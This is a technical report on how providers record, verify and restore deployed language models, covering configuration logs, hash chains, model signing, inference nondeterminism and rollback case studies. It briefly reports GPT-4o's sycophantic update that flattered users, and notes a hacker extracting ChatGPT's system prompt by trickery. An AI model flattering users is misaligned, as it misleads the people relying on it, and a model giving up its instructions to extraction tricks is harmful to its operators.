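# Records of AI Model Restorations and What Certification Documents Can Show About Changed Behaviour

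## What has to be recorded when a model is restored

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train and run these models, and sell access to them through chat apps and through an API, which lets other software send requests. Providers usually update a model after its release, and sometimes withdraw it. Some withdrawn models are later restored, and the provider then usually claims that the model is the same as before, or the same apart from a stated change. Users, regulators and auditors need records of more than the model itself to judge that claim.

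### What a deployed model consists of

At the core are the weights: billions of numbers, learned in training, that turn an input into a prediction of the next piece of text. They sit in files, and anyone who holds two copies can compare them, usually by way of a hash (a short value computed from a file that changes, for practical purposes, whenever the file does). Training has stages. A long first stage on large amounts of text produces a base model, which the developer then adjusts. OpenAI's own description of this work, as quoted by Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, begins with supervised fine-tuning, meaning further training on ideal responses that humans wrote. Reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others, commonly follows. A post-training change is any such adjustment after the main training or after certification, including direct edits to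 the weights and compression into smaller number formats. A comparison of files will show that something changed, though not what the change did to the answers. (Some developers keep a fine-tune in a separate add-on file, and then the comparison has to include that file too.)

The serving configuration is everything else that shapes an answer. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message) and safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block some requests and answers. It also includes the rules for routing requests to different servers or models, the tools the model can use, the numerical precision of the arithmetic and the settings for choosing each word. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes to a deployed system by layer. Fine-tuning and compression belong to the model layer. System prompts, classifiers,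 routing, tools and the amount of computation allowed per answer belong to the system layer. In the surface layer above these, a provider's chatbot may behave differently from its API, or one model may replace another mid-conversation. Abraham and Bucknall observe that governance rules apply mainly to the model layer, while many of the changes happen in the system layer.

A hypothetical pharmacy chain runs an assistant on a model whose weights never change. On Monday a customer asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets, and the assistant warns her that the combination can raise blood pressure and strain the kidneys. Overnight an engineer adds an instruction to the system prompt to keep answers under fifteen words. On Tuesday the assistant answers the same question with "Occasional use is usually fine; follow the dose on the packet." This reply omits the warning,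 even though the weights files on the two days are identical.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a milder case from April 2026. The company added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, that capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final responses at 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and the company removed the line four days after shipping it. Users had already been complaining for weeks because the company had lowered the default for how long the model reasons, and a bug kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that none of these changes affected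 the weights. Anthropic says that the API and the "inference layer" were unaffected, which suggests the same thing but does not state it.

### Four kinds of restoration

A rollback undoes a bad update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one from April 2025, when, after three days, the company began withdrawing an update that had made GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticeably more flattering. In a rollback the old files are recent and probably close at hand, but it is harder to identify which old version came back. Willison notes that the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o had gone through five major updates since its launch, all under one product name. A record therefore has to name a snapshot, meaning one fixed version.

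Restoring a model after a suspension is a different case, because the weights may have had nothing wrong with them. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 under US export controls. The model returned on July 1 with a new safety classifier, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Bove (2026) also reported the return in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. When a model returns with a new safeguard, "restored" cannot mean "unchanged", so the record has to list separately what stayed the same and what is new.

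Retired models tend to return after a longer gap. Providers usually shut old models down for good because running costs grow roughly in line with the number of models on offer, The Decoder reports. Anthropic had listed keeping select models available among the more speculative steps it was exploring, and Claude Opus 3 became the first exception. The company retired it on January 5, 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. After a gap of years, the weights may be intact while the chips, server software and classifiers around them have all changed. Rebuilding the old configuration may then be impossible, and bringing back old safety classifiers may also be a bad idea.

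When the running copy of a model is lost or damaged, the operator has to load an archived one, which is possible only if somebody kept the files. Anthropic has pledged to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least the life of the company. *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, a post by thezvi, quotes the aim of retaining "the ability to make past models available again" and mentions an obvious weakness, that the pledge lasts only as long as the company does. Another weakness is that the pledge concerns only weights, while the system people used also included a system prompt, classifiers and server settings.

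These kinds can overlap. A retired model may well return from an archive, and a rollback may bring a new classifier with it.

### The records

A configuration log is a dated record of which weights and serving configuration were in use, and of each change to them. It is kept continuously, even if no model is ever restored. For the pharmacy, one entry with the date, the engineer's name, the old prompt and the new one would have been enough.

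A restoration record covers a single event and states what was restored, from which copy, how it differs from the earlier version, who approved the restoration and what checks were done beforehand. It depends heavily on the log, because the differences can't be listed unless someone recorded the earlier state.

A certification packet is the bundle of documents, test results and signed statements that someone offers as evidence that a model in a stated condition meets stated requirements. The phrase has no standard definition in AI governance. The documents that now serve this purpose are the system cards and model cards in which developers report a model's capabilities, limits and test results, the technical documentation that laws such as the EU's AI Act call for, the conformity files used in product regulation, and the statements of outside auditors. Abraham and Bucknall also point to two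 newer formats, STREAM for reporting tests of advanced capabilities and Audit Cards for reporting the context and method of an evaluation. Developers, regulators and auditors wrote these formats for different readers, so the documents in a bundle may not all describe the same model on the same day. The stated condition is the most important part of the definition because a packet for last month's configuration is evidence about this month's only if a log connects the two.

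### Same files, same configuration, same behaviour

"The same model" can mean the same files, the same whole configuration or the same behaviour. Each claim needs its own evidence, because proving one does not prove the next.

The same model files can run in different configurations, and companies rely on this commercially. Abraham and Bucknall report that Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's GPT-5 models with a content filter, on by default, that OpenAI's own API lacks. They also found two hosting companies serving the same weights of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that others may download and run. Together AI used a disclosed four-bit number format, while Groq did not disclose its precision. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 seem to be an even clearer case. Anthropic describes them as one underlying model with different safeguards, with Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small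 group of trusted cybersecurity partners. However, Anthropic does not state that their weights are identical, and it counts training among Fable 5's defences, so their post-training may differ.

A service can also run several configurations at once under a single name. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company serves Claude on three families of chips, and that from August 5, 2025 a routing fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. Whether the configuration was the same on August 31 therefore depends on the request.

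A model may behave differently even when its configuration matches the one on record. Later that August, Anthropic rewrote the code that selects each word, which exposed an old fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The operation meant to find the most likely words sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain numbers of simultaneous requests and certain model configurations. The error also depended on which operations ran before or after this one, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, and a log with an ordinary level of detail would have shown no difference between the two requests.

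Testing the behaviour without answering the first two questions is reasonable up to a point, and for many users behaviour is all that matters. But a test covers only the prompts in it. The company's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the 2025 faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and in 2026 neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the users' complaints at first. A matching test result is decent evidence about the tested tasks and much weaker evidence about the rest. A more basic difficulty is that the same model does not always give the same results.

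### Why an unchanged model can answer differently twice

A language model produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The server then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Normally it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling and is enough to make two answers to the same prompt differ. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the server always picks the most likely token, so the answer should be the same every time. Test designers commonly assume that it is, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that this assumption fails in practice.

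The trouble begins with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme case:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

In the first sum, the 0.1 is lost when the computer rounds the huge number, and subtracting that number afterwards does not recover it. A model performs a vast number of additions for each token. The resulting errors are tiny and mostly harmless, but they matter when two candidate tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%; in another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two answers differed from that point on, since every later token builds on the earlier ones.

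Low-precision arithmetic makes this worse. To save memory and time, servers commonly compute in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps few digits. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU chip, two chip counts and three batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). For one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups in BF16, and zero in the 32-bit format FP32. Its answers varied in length by about 9,000 tokens. The accuracy deviation is large partly because AIME'24 has only thirty problems, so one changed answer moves the score by more than three points. On MATH500, a larger set, the deviation was about one point.

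Researchers disagree about why the order of additions varies. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads inside the chip. Thinking Machines Lab quotes and disputes their explanation, reporting that the same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on one GPU, gave bit-for-bit the same result. It attributes the variation to batching instead. The size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums and depends on how busy the server is, so a user's answer can change with the number of other people asking questions at that moment. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) follows this explanation, which fits the measurements of Yuan and colleagues well enough, since batch size was one of the things they varied. Variation from batching is harder to record because a log can list the type and number of GPUs as settings, but the batch size changes from one request to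 the next.

The lab also measured the effect by giving a large Qwen model from Alibaba the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers. All thousand answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the lab replaced the routines with versions that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all thousand answers were identical.

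Repeatable serving is therefore possible, but slower. On a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab's improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports cutting the slowdown from 61.5% to about 34%. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and computing in 32, which makes changes in the output rarer but doesn't rule them out. None of these methods guarantees the same text on different hardware. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or software version may produce a different value, and a model restored after years in an archive will probably run on a different GPU with different software.

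For models served in the ordinary way, comparing behaviour before and after a restoration requires a baseline called the self-disagreement floor. This is the rate at which an unchanged model gives different decisions because of numerical variation in serving. It excludes differences in wording, which would make the rate much higher. In the Feynman test, the most common answer appeared only 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match word for word less than one time in twelve, although both would almost always name the same birthplace.

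## Logging the configuration so that later alterations show

Most operators already keep some history of configuration changes, for example in their deployment software, but an administrator of that software can often edit the history. A configuration log has to be complete enough for an engineer to rebuild the configuration from it and make later edits visible to people outside the company.

### What an entry contains

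Each entry should list the whole configuration, even when only one setting has changed. Entries that hold only the differences are shorter, but if one goes missing, every later state becomes uncertain.

| Field | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Weights, adapters, tokenizer | A hash for each file. An adapter is a fine-tune in a separate file; the tokenizer splits text into tokens |
| Precision | The number format of the stored weights and of the arithmetic |
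| System prompt | The full text, or a hash of it with the text in a private archive |
| Safety classifiers | The version of each one, and the score at which it blocks a request or an answer |
| Routing | The rules that send requests to particular servers or models |
| Tools | The name, version and description of each tool the model can use |
| Sampling defaults | Temperature, length limits and the default amount of reasoning |
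| Software and hardware | Versions of the serving program, its libraries and the compiler; type and number of chips |
| Time | When the change reached the first server and the last one, and the time of writing |
| Author and approval | Who made the change, who approved it, and why |

The entry needs the compiler version, which few engineers would think to log, because a compiler fault caused some of Claude's wrong answers in August 2025. It also needs the classifier's threshold, because lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 makes the system refuse more requests without changing the weights. Providers often roll a change out gradually, so the entry needs the times when the first and last servers received it.

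Some of the configuration may be confidential. An operator can log the hash of a secret system prompt and later show the text to an auditor, who hashes it and checks that the result matches the log. A bare hash does little to hide a short value. There are only a few dozen plausible temperature settings, so an outsider can hash each one until one matches. The usual fix is to add a long random number to the value before hashing and keep that number with the original value.

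### Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees

Most of the formats described below use the SHA-256 hash function, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit value called a hash. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Some different files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody knows a practical way to find two that do. Matching hashes are therefore very good evidence that two files are identical. Differing hashes are weaker evidence that the weights changed, because saving the same weights in another file format also changes the hash.

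A digital signature adds evidence of who vouched for a file, which a hash alone does not provide. The signer has a secret private key and a public key that anyone may have. Software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. If someone changes a single byte of the file afterwards, the check fails. A signature identifies only a key, so an attacker who steals the private key can sign too. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), written by staff of Google, NVIDIA and other companies, gives the SolarWinds breach as an example of this risk and points to short-lived signing certificates as an emerging alternative. It also recommends that users decide whose signatures they trust before they check any.

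A model may consist of many files, and a Merkle tree reduces their hashes to one. The software hashes each file, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single value is left, the root. For four files A, B, C and D, with H for the hash function and || for joining two values end to end:

root = H( H( H(A) || H(B) ) || H( H(C) || H(D) ) )

In a hash tree, a change to any file changes the root hash. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes such a tree for large models, with one hash for each layer of weights. If a restored copy has the wrong root hash, an engineer who kept the layer hashes can identify which layers differ.

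### Chaining the entries

Hashing each log entry separately would not help much, since someone who edits an entry can replace its hash as well. A hash chain makes every hash depend on the one before:

h_t = H( h_(t−1) || entry_t )

Here entry_t is the entry at position t, h_t is its hash, and the chain starts from an agreed value h_0. Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy function that joins the digits into one number, divides it by 97 and keeps the remainder.

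The pharmacy chain logs one setting, the word limit in its assistant's system prompt, as two digits, with 00 for no limit. For each entry, the engineer's software joins the previous value to the setting, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The starting value is 11. On Monday there is no limit, so 1100 leaves 33. On Tuesday the limit is fifteen words, and 3315 leaves 17. On Wednesday, after a complaint about the missing kidney warning, the engineer raises the limit to sixty, and 1760 leaves 14. A month later, he changes the logged 15 to 50 to hide the fifteen-word limit.

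| Entry | Original limit | Original hash | Limit after the edit | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Monday | 00 | 33 | 00 | 33 |
| 2, Tuesday | 15 | 17 | 50 | 52 |
| 3, Wednesday | 60 | 14 | 60 | 22 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 52 for Tuesday, finds 17 in the log, and rejects the log. If the engineer also replaces the 17 with 52, Tuesday's entry passes but Wednesday's fails, because 5260 leaves a remainder of 22 and the log has 14. To hide the edit, he has to recompute every hash from the edited entry to the end.

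The toy function is easy to fool because it has only 97 possible values, whereas the number of possible SHA-256 values is 78 digits long. A real log also has to fix the order and format of the fields. Otherwise two programs may write the same settings differently and get different hashes, which the auditor will mistake for tampering.

### Why outsiders need a copy of the last hash

Someone who controls the whole log can easily recompute every hash. The engineer could change 17 to 52 and 14 to 22, and the edited chain would still be consistent. He could also delete the entries for Tuesday and Wednesday, since a chain that ends early has no broken link. A signature from the company doesn't prevent this if the company itself rewrites the log, because it can sign the new version with the same key.

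The engineer cannot change a hash that an outside witness, such as a customer or an auditor, has stored. The last hash depends on every entry before it, so the witness only has to store 14 and the date. Later the witness can ask for the log, recompute the hashes up to Wednesday and check whether the last one is still 14. Both the rewritten log and the shortened one fail this test. However, edits made before the witness receives the hash leave no trace. If the company sends out its latest hash every evening, the engineer has at most a day to rewrite an entry undetected.

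Recomputing a whole chain is slow when the log is long, and the operator may not want to show all of it. A Merkle tree over the entries helps with both problems. Suppose A, B, C and D are now log entries and the witness holds the root. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies C, H(D) and the joint hash of A and B. The witness hashes C, combines the result with H(D) and then with the joint hash, and checks that the final hash matches the root. This is called an inclusion proof, and it needs only about twenty hashes for a log of a million entries.

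A consistency proof shows that a longer log still contains the shorter one unchanged. Suppose the witness stored the root when the log held only A and B, and the operator now presents a root for all four entries. The operator supplies the joint hash of C and D. The witness hashes the old root together with it and should get the new root. If the operator had altered A or B in the meantime, the result would not match.

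Public append-only logs offer a way to record statements so that later alterations show. Browser makers and certificate issuers have long used one such system, Certificate Transparency, for the certificates that identify websites. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a general version of this service. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard. A company signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against its registration policy, adds it to the log and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the statement is in the log. Companies may encrypt their statements, so an AI provider could register its log entries without publishing its system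 prompt.

Under this standard, receipts must support inclusion proofs and may also support consistency proofs. The companion IETF standard defines receipts for both. A receipt for one entry shows little about the rest of the log's history, so a customer who wants evidence that nobody has rewritten the log should ask whether the service offers consistency proofs.

A dishonest service could also keep two logs and show one to the regulator and the other to customers. Each side would receive valid proofs. Birkholz and colleagues call this equivocation, and the regulator and customers can detect it by comparing their roots. A public log therefore protects people best when several unconnected parties keep its roots and occasionally compare them.

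### A chained log of model updates

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditableLLM*, built a hash chain for changes to a model's weights. Each record contains an identifier, a description of the update, the hash of the change in the parameters, the time, and the hash of the previous record. Their rule is slightly more elaborate than the one above, because the software hashes the new material first and then joins it to the chain:

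h_t = H( h_(t−1) || H( description_t || hash of the parameter change_t || time_t ) )

To measure the overhead of logging, they fine-tuned a small Meta model with about one billion parameters to predict film ratings, on a single consumer graphics card. They trained only an adapter and wrote a record at each of 1,000 steps. The run took 63.0 seconds with the log and 59.6 without it, a slowdown of 5.7%, or 3.4 milliseconds per step. Accuracy was 55.24% with the log and 55.39% without, and each record took up 611 bytes before compression. They also tampered with a log of 1,000 records by deleting a record, reordering records or corrupting a hash, with twenty trials of each. Their checker caught every case, in under 0.04 seconds on average. As they point out, this success rate is expected because of how hash chains work.

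Computing hashes accounted for 97% of the added time, and the software only had to hash changes to a small adapter. The slowdown could well be larger for someone who fine-tunes all of a large model's weights and hashes the full change at every step. The added time hardly matters for a configuration log, because operators change settings perhaps a few times a day, whereas this experiment logged about sixteen updates per second.

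Auditors can compare the logged hash of a parameter change with the real change only if they have the model from before and after the update. Li and colleagues assume that auditors don't have access to the parameters. Without that access, auditors can confirm that the chain of records is intact, but they cannot tell whether the hashes in it belong to the model the company trained.

The published checking procedure also accepts a log once it reaches the last record, without comparing the final hash to a copy held elsewhere, so someone could delete the last fifty records and the rest would still pass. Audit certificates partly address this. An auditor who approves an update issues a certificate containing the chain's hash at that point, so a log cut off before then would not match the certificate. A smaller gap is that the published rule leaves the record's identifier out of the hash, and in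 a shared service the identifier can name the client behind an update. Unless the programmer repeats the identifier in the description, someone could reassign an update to another client and the check would still pass.

Li and colleagues acknowledge a larger limit. They assume a provider who carries out updates as claimed but may later try to hide some of them. A fully dishonest provider could train a model without a log and later fabricate a complete, consistent history that ends in the right weights. Ruling this out would require outside evidence from the time of training, and they suggest trusted time stamps or logging in secure hardware.

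### Signed models and bills of materials

An operator who restores a model from an archive needs to know that the files are the right ones. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes one format for checking this, from the Open Source Security Foundation. A separate file lists every file in the model with its hash, and one signature covers the whole list. If each file were signed on its own, someone could combine the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another and every signature would still be valid.

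To verify a model, the user's software checks the signature, recomputes the hash of every listed file on disk and compares the results with the signed hashes. A single mismatch makes the check fail. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends doing this immediately before loading the model into memory, as well as after downloading it. Producers should sign as soon as training ends and again at publication, since an insider could tamper with the files in between. NVIDIA has used the format since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. The open-source *model-signing* library lets anyone produce such signatures, either with their own keys or through Sigstore, a service that removes the need to manage long-term keys.

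OMS covers the first row of the table of log fields and little else. An operator can save the system prompt and classifier settings as files in the same bundle and sign them along with the weights, but the format does not require it. When Maruseac and colleagues wrote, support for custom fields in the signature file was planned but not yet available.

In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, an issue posted on GitHub, ralphbean describes a bill of materials as an inventory of the components, training datasets, foundation models and dependencies that make up a model. The established formats are SPDX, which is also an international standard (ISO/IEC 5962:2021), and CycloneDX. Such an inventory is useful in a log because flaws are often found late. If researchers find a fault in a software library in October, an operator with inventories on file can look up which configurations since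 January included that library.

Sharif objects that both formats document a model's origins without any cryptographic verification. The objection is fair for an unsigned inventory, which anyone can edit. But ralphbean notes that a producer can wrap the inventory in the same kind of signed statement that OMS uses, so the objection is not a reason to avoid the formats. A signed inventory is as hard to alter unnoticed as the list of file hashes.

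Sharif's own proposal would link signed records from the training data to individual answers. One of the more useful records covers compression. A compressed model has different files from the original, so comparing hashes cannot show whether one came from the other. This record would contain the hashes of both, the compression method, the tool, and the size of the error that compression introduced in each layer. An unusually large error in one layer may be a sign of tampering.

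Its record of a deployment is less detailed. The fields include the weights' hash, the signing key, evidence from the hardware and the time, but none covers the system prompt, the classifiers, the routing or the sampling settings, so the record would not show the pharmacy's new word limit. The proposal also has no official standing so far. It is an internet draft by a single author, a working document that the IETF has not endorsed and that others may cite only as work in progress. Its printed expiry date was October 2, 2026.

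### False and missing entries

Hashes and signatures protect an entry only from the moment someone writes it. If the pharmacy's engineer had logged a limit of fifty words on Tuesday while putting fifteen into the system prompt, every hash and signature would still have been valid. A transparency service would not have detected the mismatch either, because under the IETF standard it applies its policy to the signer's identity and other details on the outside of a statement, without examining the content. The Coalition for Secure AI relies on reputation here. A signature ties a false claim to its author, so customers can trust that author less in future if they discover the falsehood by some other means.

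Operators can reduce false entries by having software write the log. If a program reads the system prompt from the running server and logs its hash, an engineer would have to tamper with the program to falsify the entry. This is probably the easiest improvement to make, and it also prevents honest mistakes, which are likely to be more common than lies.

Changes that were never logged are harder to detect. Removing an entry breaks the chain, but if an engineer edits the prompt directly on a server without logging the change, there is no gap to find. The IETF standard lets users collect all the registered statements about one product, but that collection won't include a change nobody registered.

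An operator can reduce the problem by promising a schedule in advance. If the pharmacy announces that it will publish an entry every day, even when nothing has changed, then a missing day stands out. Another internet draft hosted by the IETF, also only a working document, applies a similar idea to AI answers. Under that draft, a provider publicly declares that it attaches a cryptographic seal to every response, so users can recognise a missing seal as a breach of that policy. But the pharmacy's engineer can still log "no change" on the night he adds the fifteen-word limit, and nobody will find out unless they compare the log with the running system.

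## Carrying out a restoration and writing its record

Operators usually restore a model in a hurry, while users are complaining or a regulator is waiting. A fixed procedure helps because evidence about the faulty version can disappear once the earlier version is back. Writing the restoration record during the work is also easier than reconstructing it later.

### The procedure

1. Preserve the faulty state. Copy the weights, the full configuration and a sample of requests and answers, and hash the copies. If the fault is doing harm, first switch the system off or move users to another model. Singh, in *Inference-layer decision trace logging and coordinated multi-component rollback for AI Incident Response*, proposes collecting such evidence all the time. The system would write a record at every answer, including any documents it looked up, to append-only storage with a hash chain.
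2. Choose the target. Name one snapshot and one dated configuration. "The previous version" is too vague, and it may be the wrong choice, because a fault can go unnoticed through several updates.
3. Check compatibility. The old version may need a tool, a library or a data format that no longer exists, so try it on a test server first.
4. Restore all the components together. If that is impossible or unwise, treat the mixture as a new version and test it as one.
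5. Compare the hashes of the loaded files with those in the configuration log.
6. Run a fixed set of tests. The results should match those from the target's earlier time in service, apart from the self-disagreement floor. Add a test for the fault that caused the restoration.
7. List every remaining difference, including the ones that seem harmless. If there are none, write that down, because an empty field may only mean that nobody looked.
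8. Get approval from a named person who has read the list and preferably did not do the work.
9. Announce the restoration, with the snapshot, the times when the first and last servers changed, and the list of differences.

The new test in step 6 is easy to forget. When OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, it had no deployment test for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). According to OpenAI, the update generally did well in offline evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. Since the faulty version had passed those tests, passing them again would have been poor evidence that the rollback had worked.

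Willison quotes a good example of an announcement in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. In August 2025, a new version of Anthropic's serving software made some answers from Claude Opus 4.1 worse for 56.5 hours, and the company rolled the software back. Its notice gave the start and end times, the cause, and the symptoms users might have seen, such as malformed responses. Anthropic had also discovered a problem with Claude Opus 4.0, so an operator should ask which other models use a faulty component before closing the record.

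### When only part of a system goes back

tianpan.co's *The Rollback That Couldn't* (2026), an engineer's blog post, describes how a quick rollback can fail. An assistant starts inventing refund amounts, so an engineer restores last week's system prompt, which takes thirty seconds. The assistant gets worse. The old prompt refers to a tool called lookup_order, which another team has since renamed orders.search. The assistant's memory also contains notes about customers' preferences in the new prompt's format, and under the old prompt the assistant treats these notes as instructions from the user.

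In a partial rollback, some components return to an old version while others stay at the new one. This usually produces a combination that nobody has run before. If five components each have an old and a new version, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and the operator has probably tested only two, all old and all new.

Mismatches are hard to find because they rarely cause an obvious error. Ordinary software that calls a missing tool gets an error message, but a language model may call the tool with the most similar name and give no sign of uncertainty. Tools can also change while keeping their names. According to tianpan.co, rewording a tool's description changes how likely the model is to select it, and a search tool that switches from approximate to exact matching may look the same from outside. When the three teams investigate, the prompt team finds that the current prompt works with the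 current tools, the tools team finds only valid calls, and the memory team finds no corrupted data, but nobody has tested the old prompt with the new tools and the new memory.

Restoring old weights but keeping a new prompt can cause similar trouble. Suppose the pharmacy chain's new model is too wordy, so the engineer adds an instruction to be brief and skip the pleasantries. He then finds other faults in the new model and restores the old one, which was already terse, but leaves the instruction in place. Customers now get curter answers than either model gave before. A new safety filter may also block harmless answers from the old model if its designers set the threshold using the new model's answers, which are phrased differently.

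### Restoring five components in one operation

Singh's remedy is to treat a rollback as one operation on five separately versioned components. A single composite identifier selects all five versions. The operation is atomic, meaning that either all the components change or none does, and it begins only after a compatibility check succeeds. If the pharmacy called last month's release R14, the engineer would request R14 and could not restore its prompt alone.

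| Component | Example at the pharmacy | Likely result if it alone stays new |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The assistant's model files | The fault remains, if the new weights caused it |
| Inference configuration | System prompt, temperature and length limit | The old model follows instructions meant for the new one |
| Versions of dependent services | Stock lookup and the drug-interaction database | The old prompt refers to a tool that no longer exists |
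| Safety policy | The filter for questions about overdoses | The filter judges answers that nobody tested it on |
| Reference to the training data | The label of the archived fine-tuning data | Answers stay the same, but investigators may examine the wrong data |

The training-data reference is the only item the running system doesn't use, but it is still useful in a record. If the fault came from bad training examples, the engineers need to know which data produced which weights before they train a replacement.

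An atomic rollback is simple on one server but harder across thousands. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours, partly to keep the service stable, and some users got the old version before others. A large provider can probably guarantee only that each request goes to either the complete old version or the complete new one. That would still prevent the mixtures if the system also keeps each conversation on one version throughout.

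Singh's five components also leave out the assistant's memory, which is the hardest part to restore. While a bad version runs, it may save wrong notes about users, and these remain after the weights and prompt are restored. Deleting everything from that period would also delete things users wanted the assistant to remember. INTERSECT, an architecture for scientific computing systems, combines saved snapshots with a log of the events between them, so an operator can load the last good snapshot and replay what happened since. Replaying everything in an assistant's memory would also bring back the bad notes. The operator therefore has to label each note with the version that wrote it, starting before anything goes wrong.

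Sometimes the operator should not restore all five components, for example when a model returns from suspension with a new safety filter. The operator can then test the new combination like any other release and give it its own identifier, since the record should not call it R14.

### The rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had decided the model's behaviour was not good enough. It changed the system prompt late that night as a quick fix and started the full rollback on Monday. On Tuesday Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that all free users had the old version back and that paid users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

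Outsiders know something about the prompt change only because a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had tricked the model into revealing its instructions. Willison (2025) published the differences in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" with one to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later said that the earlier instruction had not caused the flattery. The new prompt was a temporary workaround while OpenAI restored the old model.

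Accounts differ on whether OpenAI kept using the workaround after the rollback. Fortune (2025) describes the second prompt as the one in use afterwards, whereas Willison's account suggests that OpenAI needed it only until the rollback. If Fortune is right, the rollback was partial, with the old weights running under a new prompt. OpenAI's announcements do not make clear which account is correct. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists further work on system prompts among the next steps, so the prompt may never have returned to its earlier text.

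OpenAI did not name the restored snapshot either. It wrote of "an earlier version" in its first notice and "the previous GPT‑4o version" in its longer account. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* gives exact names, gpt-4o-2025-04-25 for the faulty update and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 for its replacement, but neither name appears in OpenAI's two posts. The second name is also doubtful, because OpenAI updated ChatGPT's model often and a snapshot from five months earlier is unlikely to have been the previous version.

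OpenAI also did not explain in either post what happened to memories that ChatGPT saved while the faulty update was live. It had found that users' saved memories made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### GPT-4o's removal and return in August 2025

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and retired several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes the release notes announcing this. Many users were upset, and some had come to depend on the model emotionally. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one user who said it helped them through anxiety and depression.

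On August 8 Altman promised that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o and that ChatGPT would show more clearly which model was answering, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduces. Dana (2025), in *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*, wrote on OpenAI's user forum that the model appeared on some accounts on August 8 and 9 and then disappeared again. On August 12 Altman posted that GPT-4o was back for all paid users by default, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). As in the April posts, he did not name a snapshot.

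Some users thought that a different model had come back. The blog post *ChatGPT 4o already back for Plus users* (2025) describes the restored model's answers as closer to GPT-5's "in my limited testing". When the blogger asked the model why, it replied that the weights might be the same while OpenAI had changed other settings. This is possible, but the model's reply is not evidence for it, because a model cannot inspect the server it runs on.

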